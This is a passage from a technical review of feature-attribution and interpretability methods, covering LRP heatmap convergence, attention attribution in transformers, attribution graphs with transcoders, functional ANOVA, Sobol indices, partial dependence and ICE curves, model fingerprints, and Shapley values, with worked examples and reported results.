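To see how much this matters in practice, Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images. They first compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The converging methods scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the z+ heatmaps for the two animals were almost the same. Sixt and colleagues then replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last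 layer, a check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The converging methods still produced similar heatmaps after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

Their third test measured the convergence directly by propagating two random relevance vectors backward from a late layer and comparing their directions. Every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

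Negative numbers prevent the collapse. A matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) turns every vector by 45°, so the angle between two vectors stays the same however many times we apply it. Gradients contain negative entries, and so does the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative scores separately but lets them mix at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they identified the cause.

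Using the basic rule in the final dense layers and an αβ rule below them only partly fixes the problem. The class can then change which regions of VGG-16's heatmap are bright, but not the details within them. The problem went unnoticed for years partly because images in the usual benchmarks mostly show a single object, so nobody needed to compare heatmaps for two objects.

### The alignment reply

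Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, gives similar heatmaps and is also insensitive to random weights, but the rank-one theorem doesn't cover it. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose an explanation for both cases. They show that these rules all remove terms that point away from a layer's activations. The remaining weight vectors lie on the same side as the input, so their sum resembles the input. For a network with one large hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction, they prove that the result is approximately proportional to the input.

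On this view, a heatmap changes little when the weights are randomised because random weights also reproduce the input. Training makes the heatmap more selective. In a trained VGG-16, the heatmap for an image of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it, because the background didn't activate the higher layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that heatmaps show which input information the model uses and shouldn't be read as importance scores.

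They tested their account against the rank-one explanation by setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them. This removed much of the heatmaps' content, although they read the rank-one result as implying that no change to the top layers should matter. The test seems less decisive than they suggest. Convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so the top layers can still determine which regions are highlighted, and the test kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layer. In any case, their reply explains the insensitivity but doesn't remove it. If randomising the layers that choose between "cat" and "dog" leaves the heatmap unchanged, the heatmap can't explain why the model chose "cat".

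### Learning to run the network backward

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) replaces the hand-written rules with a learned inverse. Starting from the output, the method fits a map for each layer that reconstructs the layer's input X as well as possible from the signal S propagated back to that layer. For a dense layer, it chooses W and b by ordinary least squares, minimising ‖X − (WS + b)‖². For max-pooling, it uses the stored positions of the largest values, and units that were off for the input being explained stay off. The attribution is the product of the fitted weights.

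In the running example, the least-squares reconstruction of x1 from the ReLU output u is 1/3 + 2u/3, because x1 must be 1 when u is 1 and is 1 in one of three equally likely cases when u is 0.

When Deng and colleagues fed the reconstructed images back into the model, the output scores changed on average by 10.1% for a fully connected network and 16.5% for a convolutional one, both trained on handwritten digits, and by 21.1% for a network trained on small colour photographs. The heatmaps also distinguished a dog from a cat in the same picture. To test how well the heatmaps located an object, the researchers took as many top-scoring pixels as the object's bounding box contains and measured the share that fell inside the box. The share was 64.8% for the VGG-19 classifier, compared with 51.8% for the best alternative.

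But a learned inverse also reflects which inputs tend to occur together in the data. Suppose we add to the running example a fourth input, x4, which always equals x1 and which the model ignores. Least squares reconstructs x4 as accurately as x1 and gives it the same weight of 2/3, although changing x4 never changes the output.

### Attention and normalisation

Transformers contain two operations in which inputs rescale each other. An attention layer computes, for each token, a weighted average of value vectors from the tokens it can attend to. The weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the queries Q and keys K are linear functions of the tokens, d is the length of each query or key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is AV, where V contains the value vectors. A token can therefore affect the output through its value or by changing how much attention other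 tokens receive. Layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, so increasing one coordinate can shrink the others.

Relevance rules have to divide the credit between the attention weights A and the values V. Suppose two tokens have values 4 and 0 and attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. CP-LRP, a version of LRP for transformers, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all 3 to the first token's value. This ignores a token's influence on attention. A newer version, AttnLRP, gives 1.5 to the values and 1.5 to the attention weights, then passes the attention weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. It always splits credit equally between two multiplied factors, which is an assumption.

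Equal splitting makes the scores depend on how a product is bracketed. You et al. show this with x1x2x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1x2)x3, then x3 gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. If it computes x1(x2x3), then x1 gets 12 instead. They also trained attention networks without softmax on handwritten digits, and found a correlation of only 0.79 between the AttnLRP scores of two networks that computed the same function in different orders. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 1.

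They then compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one token is masked. They used BERT, an early transformer, to classify short sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. The table also includes a deletion test, which compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first. Higher numbers are better in every column. Attention rollout is a simpler method that multiplies the attention weights across layers.

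| Method | Leave-one-out correlation, SST | Leave-one-out correlation, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST than AttnLRP does, and applying CP-LRP's treatment of attention one layer at a time helped most in the middle and late layers. You et al. attribute the difference partly to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses a local slope to approximate the effect of removing a token. But AttnLRP did slightly better on the deletion test on SST, so which method is more accurate depends on the test.

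A low correlation with leave-one-out also doesn't prove that a method is wrong. In the running example, leave-one-out and integrated gradients are both exact at (1, 1, 1), but they disagree because leave-one-out counts the interaction twice. The near-zero correlations for integrated gradients on real text are still a good reason not to use it to approximate leave-one-out with less compute.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) splits the gradient of vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, into two parts. It writes each layer as L(X)X plus a bias, where the linear map L(X) depends on the input. The derivative is then the sum of L(X), called the effective transformation, and a term for how L changes with the input. For example, if the input is a single number x, L(x) = x and the bias is zero, the layer computes x². At x = 3 the slope is 6, and each part contributes 3. Multiplying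 the full slope by the input gives 18, while multiplying only the effective transformation by the input gives 9, the layer's actual output.

DAVE drops the second part because it makes heatmaps unstable. It then averages the effective transformation over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image to remove grid patterns caused by the patches. In a test of whether the highest-scoring location falls on the object, DAVE scored 51% to 66% on four models, compared with 50% to 58% for the best competing method on each and 32% to 40% for integrated gradients. On a second measure, the share of the total attribution inside the object's bounding box, DAVE scored highest on three of the four models.

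These tests assume that the model relies on the object, so they would penalise an accurate heatmap of a model that relies on the background. As in CP-LRP, dropping the second part also means that a patch gets no credit for redirecting attention.

### Attribution graphs in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also holds attention fixed, but it traces a language model's output back through intermediate concepts to the prompt. Besides attention, each transformer layer usually has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Because single MLP neurons often seem to respond to unrelated concepts, the researchers train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the MLP outputs using millions of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper calls these units features, but other researchers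 call them latents, which avoids confusion with the model's inputs.

The MLPs, attention and normalisation are all nonlinear. To make the tracing linear for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues do the following:

- replace the MLPs with the transcoder
- fix the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt
- fix the denominators used in normalisation in the same way
- add constant error terms that make up the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's imitations

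The input to each latent t is then a sum of contributions a_s × w_{s→t}, where a_s is the activation of an earlier latent s and w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t through the fixed attention layers. Tokens and error terms contribute in the same way. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold above which a latent becomes active.

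*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows with Gemma 3 that the same approach works for models that read images. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the same fixed components, then prunes each graph to the latents that account for 80% of the effect on the output.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

With the error terms included, the substitute reproduces the original model's output exactly on the chosen prompt. As the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this match is guaranteed because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses. The match therefore doesn't show that the graph explains the computation.

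A harder test is to run the model with the transcoder replacing the MLPs and no error terms. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gave about 50% as the result for this kind of full replacement. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million latents.

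Two scores measure how much the error terms matter within a graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from latents or tokens, and the rest came from error terms. (This differs from the completeness of attributions.) The replacement score includes only influence traceable all the way back to the prompt's tokens, so small gaps at each step add up along a path. It was 0.61 in the same example. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was 0.78 and the replacement score was 0.37.

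Pruning a graph to make it readable also makes it less complete. For a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while milder pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. On unusual text, the method can fail altogether. When a user scrambled the spelling and capitals in a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

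An attribution graph that holds the attention weights fixed can leave out the main step. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention by breaking down the score before the softmax, which is a product of a query and a key. If both are sums of latents, multiplying them out gives one term for each pair of a query latent and a key latent.

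For Aunt Sally, the large terms included pairs that match names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding latents on "Sally" in the attention calculation of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. However, to track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with a different set of latents, so attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear. The method also explains the scores before the softmax, but does not directly explain how tokens compete for attention.

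Other researchers try to simplify the model before explaining it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training made GPT-2's attention sparse, so 16.1 times fewer token pairs were needed to account for 90% of the attribution. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a way to trace attention decisions from a single run without retraining the model.

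*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) questions whether transcoders are necessary. It finds that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits of learned latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Tracing neurons directly avoids the transcoder's reconstruction error, but it still needs a rule for assigning credit across nonlinear steps.

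### Checking a trace by changing the model's state

A graph describes a substitute model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses by switching off latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are useful for deciding what to test. They are less reliable for predicting exact effects over many layers. When the researchers made the same change in the original and substitute models, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

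*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) shows how such a test can correct the interpretation a graph suggests. In Qwen-3 models completing rhyming couplets, the graphs identified latents for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. Suppressing these and strengthening the latents for another rhyme made the 14-billion-parameter model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not clearly fit it better. The latents therefore influence the final word, but the experiment gives little evidence that the model plans the whole line around it.

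### What depends on the model and what on the rule

Some conclusions follow from the network alone. If no path connects an input to an output, the input can't affect it. In a language model that reads from left to right, for instance, no later token can affect an earlier prediction. Where the gradient exists, it gives the exact effect of a very small change. And if an input acts separately from all the others, as x3 does in the running example, the methods below agree on its contribution at (1, 1, 1):

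| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, from (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, from (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

x1 and x2 also have the same combined contribution, 1, in each of the last three rows. x1's share depends on the baseline and the rule, because the ReLU outputs that 1 only when both inputs are on. When attention weights are multiplied by values, the split of credit between them also depends on the baseline and the rule.

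## How is a model split into single-feature effects and interactions?

The backward methods have to divide the threshold unit's contribution between x1 and x2. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) can instead give part of it to the pair itself. It writes a model as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to one term for all the features together. These terms are the model's components. For three features,

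f(x) = f∅ + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f3(x3) + f12(x1, x2) + f13(x1, x3) + f23(x2, x3) + f123(x1, x2, x3).

Any model fits this form if we put everything into the last term and set the others to zero, so the definition has to specify how much of the model goes into each term. The functional ANOVA does this by averaging, starting with the smallest sets of features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the version for independent features to Hoeffding's 1948 work. Correlated features need a more complicated definition.

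### Averaging and subtracting

The calculation works upward from the constant:

1. The constant f∅ is the model's average output.
2. For the main effect of x1, we fix x1, average the output over all the other features and subtract the constant: f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − f∅.
3. For the interaction of x1 and x2, we fix both, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two main effects: f12(x1, x2) = E[f | x1, x2] − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − f∅.
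4. For a larger set, we fix all its features, average over the rest, and subtract the components of every smaller set inside it.

Written in averages alone, step 3 becomes E[f | x1, x2] − E[f | x1] − E[f | x2] + E[f]. This has the same signs as the four-query test for interactions, with averages in place of single queries. The general formula is

fS = ΣT⊆S (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f | xT],

where |S| is the number of features in the set S, and the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set.

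In the running example, f equals x1x2 + x3/2 on all eight inputs and averages 1/2. If we fix x1 and average over the other two features, we get x1/2 + 1/4. Subtracting the constant leaves

f1(x1) = x1/2 − 1/4 = (x1 − 1/2)/2.

The main effects of x2 and x3 have the same form. For the pair, averaging over x3 alone gives x1x2 + 1/4, and subtracting the constant and the two main effects leaves

f12(x1, x2) = x1x2 − x1/2 − x2/2 + 1/4 = (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2).

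The other components are zero because x3 acts separately. With x3 on, the components add up as follows:

| x1 | x2 | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | x3 alone | Pair x1, x2 | Sum = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

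In the second row, x1 has a main effect of 0.25, but switching it off would leave the output unchanged. As x1 goes from 1 to 0, its main effect falls by 0.5 and the pair component rises by 0.5, so the two changes cancel. Without the pair component, the sum at (0, 0, 0) would be −0.25, which the model never outputs.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that when every input is a fair coin flip, the components are multiples of parity functions. The parity function of a set of features is 1 if an even number of them are on and −1 if an odd number are. In the running example, f equals 1/2, minus 1/4 of the parity function of each single feature, plus 1/4 of the parity function of {x1, x2}.

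The components depend on the distribution of inputs as well as the model, and real inputs are rarely fair coin flips. If x2 were on 90% of the time, the main effect of x1 would grow from ±0.25 to ±0.45, because x1 would more often be paired with an x2 that is on.

### Why the variances add up

*Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) defines the components by requiring each one to average to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of its other features. For example, with x2 fixed at 1, the pair component is −0.25 when x1 is 0 and 0.25 when x1 is 1, so it averages to zero over x1.

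Any two components are therefore orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero. Two different feature sets S and T differ in at least one feature, say xi, which belongs to S but not to T. When we average the product fS × fT over xi first, fT stays constant and fS averages to zero, so the product does too. This step requires the features to be independent, because otherwise the distribution of xi would change with the values of the other features.

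The variance of f is the average of (f − f∅)². When we expand this square, all the products of different components vanish, which leaves

Var(f) = Σ Var(fS).

Each of the four components in the running example is always 0.25 or −0.25, so each has a variance of 1/16. These variances add up to 1/4, the variance of the eight outputs. The main effects and the interaction therefore each account for a quarter of the variance.

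Orthogonality also makes the main effects the best additive approximation, meaning that no other sum of single-feature functions has a smaller average squared error. In the running example, the best additive model explains only 75% of the variance, because the remaining 25% comes from the pair's interaction.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which Ilya Sobol' introduced in the early 1990s, turn these variances into shares. The first-order index of a feature is the share that belongs to its main effect:

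Si = Var(fi) / Var(f).

The total index also includes every interaction that involves the feature:

STi = ΣS∋i Var(fS) / Var(f).

| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first-order indices add up to 3/4 because they leave out the interaction, while the total indices add up to 5/4 because they count it once for each feature involved. If a feature's two indices differ, it interacts with at least one other feature, but the difference isn't enough to identify which.

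We can also calculate a feature's total index without finding the components, by fixing every other feature, averaging the variance that remains, and dividing by the full variance. For x1, the remaining variance is 1/4 when x2 is on and 0 when x2 is off. The average is 1/8, which is half of 1/4.

The shares are usually less even. Ferrere and colleagues tested their method on a function that reduces to the sign of x1 − x2/2, where both features take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. For this function, x1 alone accounts for 78% of the variance, x2 alone for 11% and their interaction for 11%.

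According to *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes* (2025), researchers have used this kind of analysis in heart screening, additive manufacturing and the tuning of machine-learning systems. The share of variance due to main effects depends heavily on the task. Ferrere and colleagues applied a generalised decomposition, which allows dependent features, to several trained classifiers. Main effects explained nearly all the variation in predicted probability for a classifier that recognises edible mushrooms, 45% for one trained on the board game Connect-4, and 0.3% for one trained on poker hands. The poker result makes sense because knowing a single card helps very little in predicting whether a hand contains a pair or a flush.

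### Curves for single features

An index gives the size of an effect but not its direction or shape. For those, analysts usually plot the partial dependence of the model on a feature, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. It is the average output when we set the feature to a chosen value and let the others vary:

PDj(xj) = E[f(xj, X−j)] ≈ (1/n) Σi f(xj, x−j(i)).

Here X−j stands for all the features except j, and x−j(i) for their values in row i of a dataset. To estimate one point of the curve, we set feature j to a chosen value in every row, run the model on the altered rows and average the outputs. We repeat this for other values. If the features are independent, the main effect of feature j is the curve minus the model's average output.

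Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe partial dependence as a generalised regression coefficient, because for a linear regression it is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. However, the curve can be flat even if the feature matters a great deal. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues generated 1,000 observations from

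Y = 0.2X1 − 5X2 + 10X2 × 1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise,

where the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and 1(X3 ≥ 0) is 1 if X3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope of X2 is 5 in one half of the cases and −5 in the other half. When they fitted a boosted tree model to the data, its partial dependence on X2 was nearly flat. The Sobol indices of the noise-free function reveal the problem: the first-order index of X2 is 0, but its total index is 99.8%.

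Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the individual curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one row changes when one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. For X2, the ICE plot shows one group of curves that rises and another that falls. In the running example, the ICE curves for x1 are flat when x2 is off and rise by 1 when x2 is on. Their average rises by 0.5, which is not the effect of x1 in any row.

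If a feature has no interactions, its ICE curves differ only in height. Differences in height can hide differences in shape, so Goldstein and colleagues also used centred curves, which all start from zero at a chosen value, and plots of each curve's slope. They applied these to a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the centred curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring them by the number of rooms showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

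Colouring the curves by a second feature still requires the analyst to guess which feature to use. *VINE* (2019) adds that when there are many cases, the curves overlap and can hide the interesting ones. Researchers have since developed methods that split the data into regions with similar curves.

### How accurate are the curves?

An estimated curve can be wrong because the model is wrong or because the average uses too few rows. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate these errors by comparing the estimated curve with the one we would get from the true relationship between the features and the outcome. The average squared error has four sources:

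- **Model bias:** models of this kind systematically predict too much or too little, even on average over many training sets.
- **Estimation bias:** the average may be off if the same rows both trained the model and produced the curve. It is zero on fresh data.
- **Model variance:** a different training set would have produced a different model.
- **Estimation variance:** a different sample of rows would have given a different average for the same model.

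The two biases are summed and then squared, and the two variances are added to the result. The estimation variance at a point is the variance of the ICE curves at that point, divided by the number of rows. If we centre the curve by subtracting its average, only interactions contribute to this variance, because differences in height between the ICE curves cancel.

In the running example, the centred curve for x1 should be 0.25 at x1 = 1. With 100 random rows, the estimate has a standard error of 0.025 because it depends on how many of the rows have x2 on. The centred curve for x3 is exactly 0.25 with any number of rows.

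Heiß and colleagues measured the errors in simulations with three known functions. They fitted boosted trees (XGBoost) and spline-based additive models with pairwise interactions, each in a carefully tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. They estimated the curves on the training data, on a held-out 20% of the data, and by five-fold cross-validation. This last method trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, estimates each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the curves.

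One of the functions contains the term 10 sin(πx1x2), which makes the true curve for x1 span about 7 units. With boosted trees and 1,250 observations, the variances for this curve were:

| Model | Data for the curve | Model variance | Estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Training | 0.0209 | 0.0008 |
| Tuned | Held-out | 0.0241 | 0.0039 |
| Tuned | Cross-validation | 0.0182 | 0.0008 |
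| Overfitted | Training | 0.0833 | 0.0029 |
| Overfitted | Held-out | 0.0974 | 0.0146 |
| Overfitted | Cross-validation | 0.0432 | 0.0028 |

Most of the variance came from the model rather than the sample of rows. For the tuned model on held-out data, the total squared error, including bias, was 0.0416, or a typical error of about 0.2 on the 7-unit scale. With 10,000 observations, the typical error fell to about 0.09.

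Practitioners disagree about whether to estimate feature effects on training or held-out data. In these simulations, using the training data added no noticeable bias to partial dependence, even for overfitted models, while the smaller held-out sample increased the variance. Heiß and colleagues therefore consider training data safe and often preferable, and recommend cross-validation when a model may be overfitted. They tested only two types of model, on functions with a few features, so their findings may not hold for large neural networks.

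Model bias can be much larger than either variance. In another simulation, the true function was x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, and the centred curve for x1 should have been the line x1. The tuned boosted trees had a typical error of about 0.55 with 1,250 observations and about 0.42 with 10,000. Almost all of this error was bias. The tuned spline model had an error of less than 0.1 at both sample sizes. The trees probably did so badly because x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, so many of the altered rows combined values that were rarely found together in the training data.

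All four errors matter if we want to know how a feature relates to the outcome in the world. If we only want to know what one particular model does, model bias and model variance don't count as errors, because the curve should reproduce the model's mistakes. Only the error from averaging over a sample of rows remains, and for the tuned trees in the table it was typically between 0.03 and 0.06 units. Cross-validation is also less suited to this second purpose because it averages the curves of five models, none of which is the model trained on all the data.

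### Changing the data or the model

The choice of rows can change a curve even if the model stays the same. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If x2 is uniform between −1 and 1, the partial dependence on x1 is flat at 0.5. If x2 is uniform between −1 and 3, the curve jumps from 0.25 for negative x1 to 0.75 for positive x1.

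They prove that if the model's outputs always lie between −B and B, no point on the curve can move by more than 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The actual change can be much smaller than this limit. In the running example, B is 1.5. If the probability that x2 is on rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the distance is 0.4 and the limit is 1.2, but the curve for x1 moves by at most 0.4.

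Baniecki and colleagues used a search algorithm to alter the data so that the curves of fixed neural networks moved as much as possible. The algorithm could drastically change the curves in most cases for a network that predicts diabetes, trained on a dataset of 768 patients, but it often had little success on an easier synthetic task. An auditor who receives both a model and the data for the plots from the same company should therefore check where the data came from.

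A simpler limit applies when the model changes. If no output changes by more than some amount, neither does any average of outputs. Baniecki and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of networks for six datasets, one layer after another from the output backward. This resembles the randomisation test that the z+ heatmaps failed. Partial dependence curves changed in response to the noise, as they should. Accumulated local effects, an alternative for correlated features, often changed much less.

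Different models can have similar partial dependence curves. The additive function x1/2 + x2/2 + x3/2 − 1/4 has the same three curves as the running example. To tell the two apart, we need to look at ICE curves or pairs of features.

### The model fingerprint

The model fingerprint of Li, Turkington and Yazdani combines single-feature curves and pairs into one summary of a model. All three worked at State Street Associates, part of the financial firm State Street, and they developed the method to explain investment models. In *Model Fingerprint* (2026), Li, Li and Turkington, also from State Street, extended it to a faster version with a residual. The full procedure is:

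1. Estimate the partial dependence curve of each feature and subtract its average.
2. Fit a straight line to the curve by least squares. The linear effect is the mean absolute deviation of the line from its own average.
3. The nonlinear effect is the mean absolute distance between the curve and the line.
4. For each pair, estimate the average output for every combination of the two features' values. Subtract the overall average and the two centred curves from step 1. The pairwise effect is the mean absolute value of what remains.
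5. For any prediction, subtract the constant, the single-feature effects and the pairwise effects from the output. The residual contains all the interactions of three or more features.

For independent features, steps 1 and 4 give the components of the functional ANOVA. The 2026 paper defines these components with conditional averages, which changes them only if features are correlated. In the running example, each feature has a linear effect of 0.25 and no nonlinear effect, since a line can pass through any two points. The pair x1, x2 has an effect of 0.25, and the residual is zero.

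The effects are in the units of the model's output, so an analyst can read them as euros or percentage points. But unlike variances, mean absolute deviations don't add up to a total. The four effects in the running example sum to 1, while the output's mean absolute deviation is 0.375.

For a single prediction, the signed components do add up. In the 2026 paper's example, a house has a predicted price of $380,000, compared with an average of $250,000. The single-feature effects are $50,000 for its downtown location, $20,000 for its size and $10,000 for its age. The interaction between location and size adds another $30,000, and each of the other two pairs adds $10,000. These six effects account for the whole $130,000 difference, so the three-way interaction is zero.

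Li and colleagues tested the original fingerprint on models that predict one-month returns of pairs of major currencies. They trained a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a neural network on five predictors, using data from 1990 to 2015. In all three models, the strongest interaction was between the interest rate difference and currency market turbulence. In calm markets the models predicted higher returns for currencies with higher interest rates, and in very turbulent markets they predicted lower returns for them. A single curve for the interest rate difference would have averaged over this reversal.

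The residual saves a great deal of computation, because 50 features form 1,275 singles and pairs but about 10^15 sets in total. But we no longer know which features the residual belongs to. If users want one score per feature, Li and colleagues suggest dividing the residual equally among all features, though they acknowledge that a feature with no effect can then receive some credit.

Suppose we stop at single-feature effects in the running example and add a fourth input that the model ignores. At (1, 1, 1), the residual is 0.25, whatever the value of the fourth input. Splitting this residual equally among the four inputs gives the ignored input a score of 0.0625 and raises the score of x3 from 0.25 to 0.3125, although x3 takes part in no interaction. If we had all the components, we could split each one equally among only the features it involves. The resulting scores would be the Shapley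 values, and the ignored input would get zero.

The 2026 paper reports that single features and pairs accounted for about 97% of the predictions of a neural network trained on California house prices, a dataset with only eight features. The paper's conclusion overstates the speed advantage. It lists Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, among the methods whose computing time grows exponentially, but the paper's timings show polynomial growth for Deep SHAP too.

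The currency models show that the residual can matter even with only five predictors. In 2020, Li and colleagues built portfolios from parts of each model's predictions, starting with the linear effects, then adding the pairwise effects, the nonlinear effects and finally the residual. They credited each part with the change in returns when they added it, so the credit depends partly on the order. For 2002, the pairwise effects would have caused a large loss in all three models, but the higher-order interactions reversed it.

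## How are interactions measured and credited to features?

A functional ANOVA of ten features has 1,023 components besides the constant, but someone whose loan application was rejected usually wants one number for income and one for debt. We therefore have to divide each interaction among the features involved. The most common way to do this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among its players.

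### The Shapley value

Here the players are the features, and the amount to share is the model's output minus the baseline output. We also need a value function v(S), a rule that gives the model's output when we know only the features in the set S. If the features are independent, we can average over the unknown ones, while correlated features allow several reasonable rules. At (1, 1, 1) in the running example, averaging gives:

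| Known features | None | Any one | x1 and x2 | x3 and one other | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 |

We now reveal the features one at a time in a random order and credit each with the change in v when it appears. The Shapley value of feature i is its average credit over all orders:

φi = ΣS [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here p is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

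Three features have six possible orders. x1 adds 0.5 in the three orders where x2 comes before it and 0.25 in the other three, so its Shapley value is 3/8. By symmetry, x2 also gets 3/8. x3 adds 0.25 in every order, so it gets 1/4. The three values sum to 1, the difference between the output of 1.5 and the average output of 0.5.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

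- **Linearity:** if we add two models, each feature's scores add up too.
- **Symmetry:** features that play the same role get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores satisfy completeness.

These axioms also show what the Shapley value does with the components of the functional ANOVA. By linearity, we can treat each component as a separate game. The component of a set S contributes its full amount once we know every feature in S and nothing before that, because it averages to zero over any unknown one. Features outside S are dummies and get nothing. Those inside S are symmetric, so they share the amount equally. Adding up the shares gives

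φi = ΣS∋i fS(xS) / |S|.

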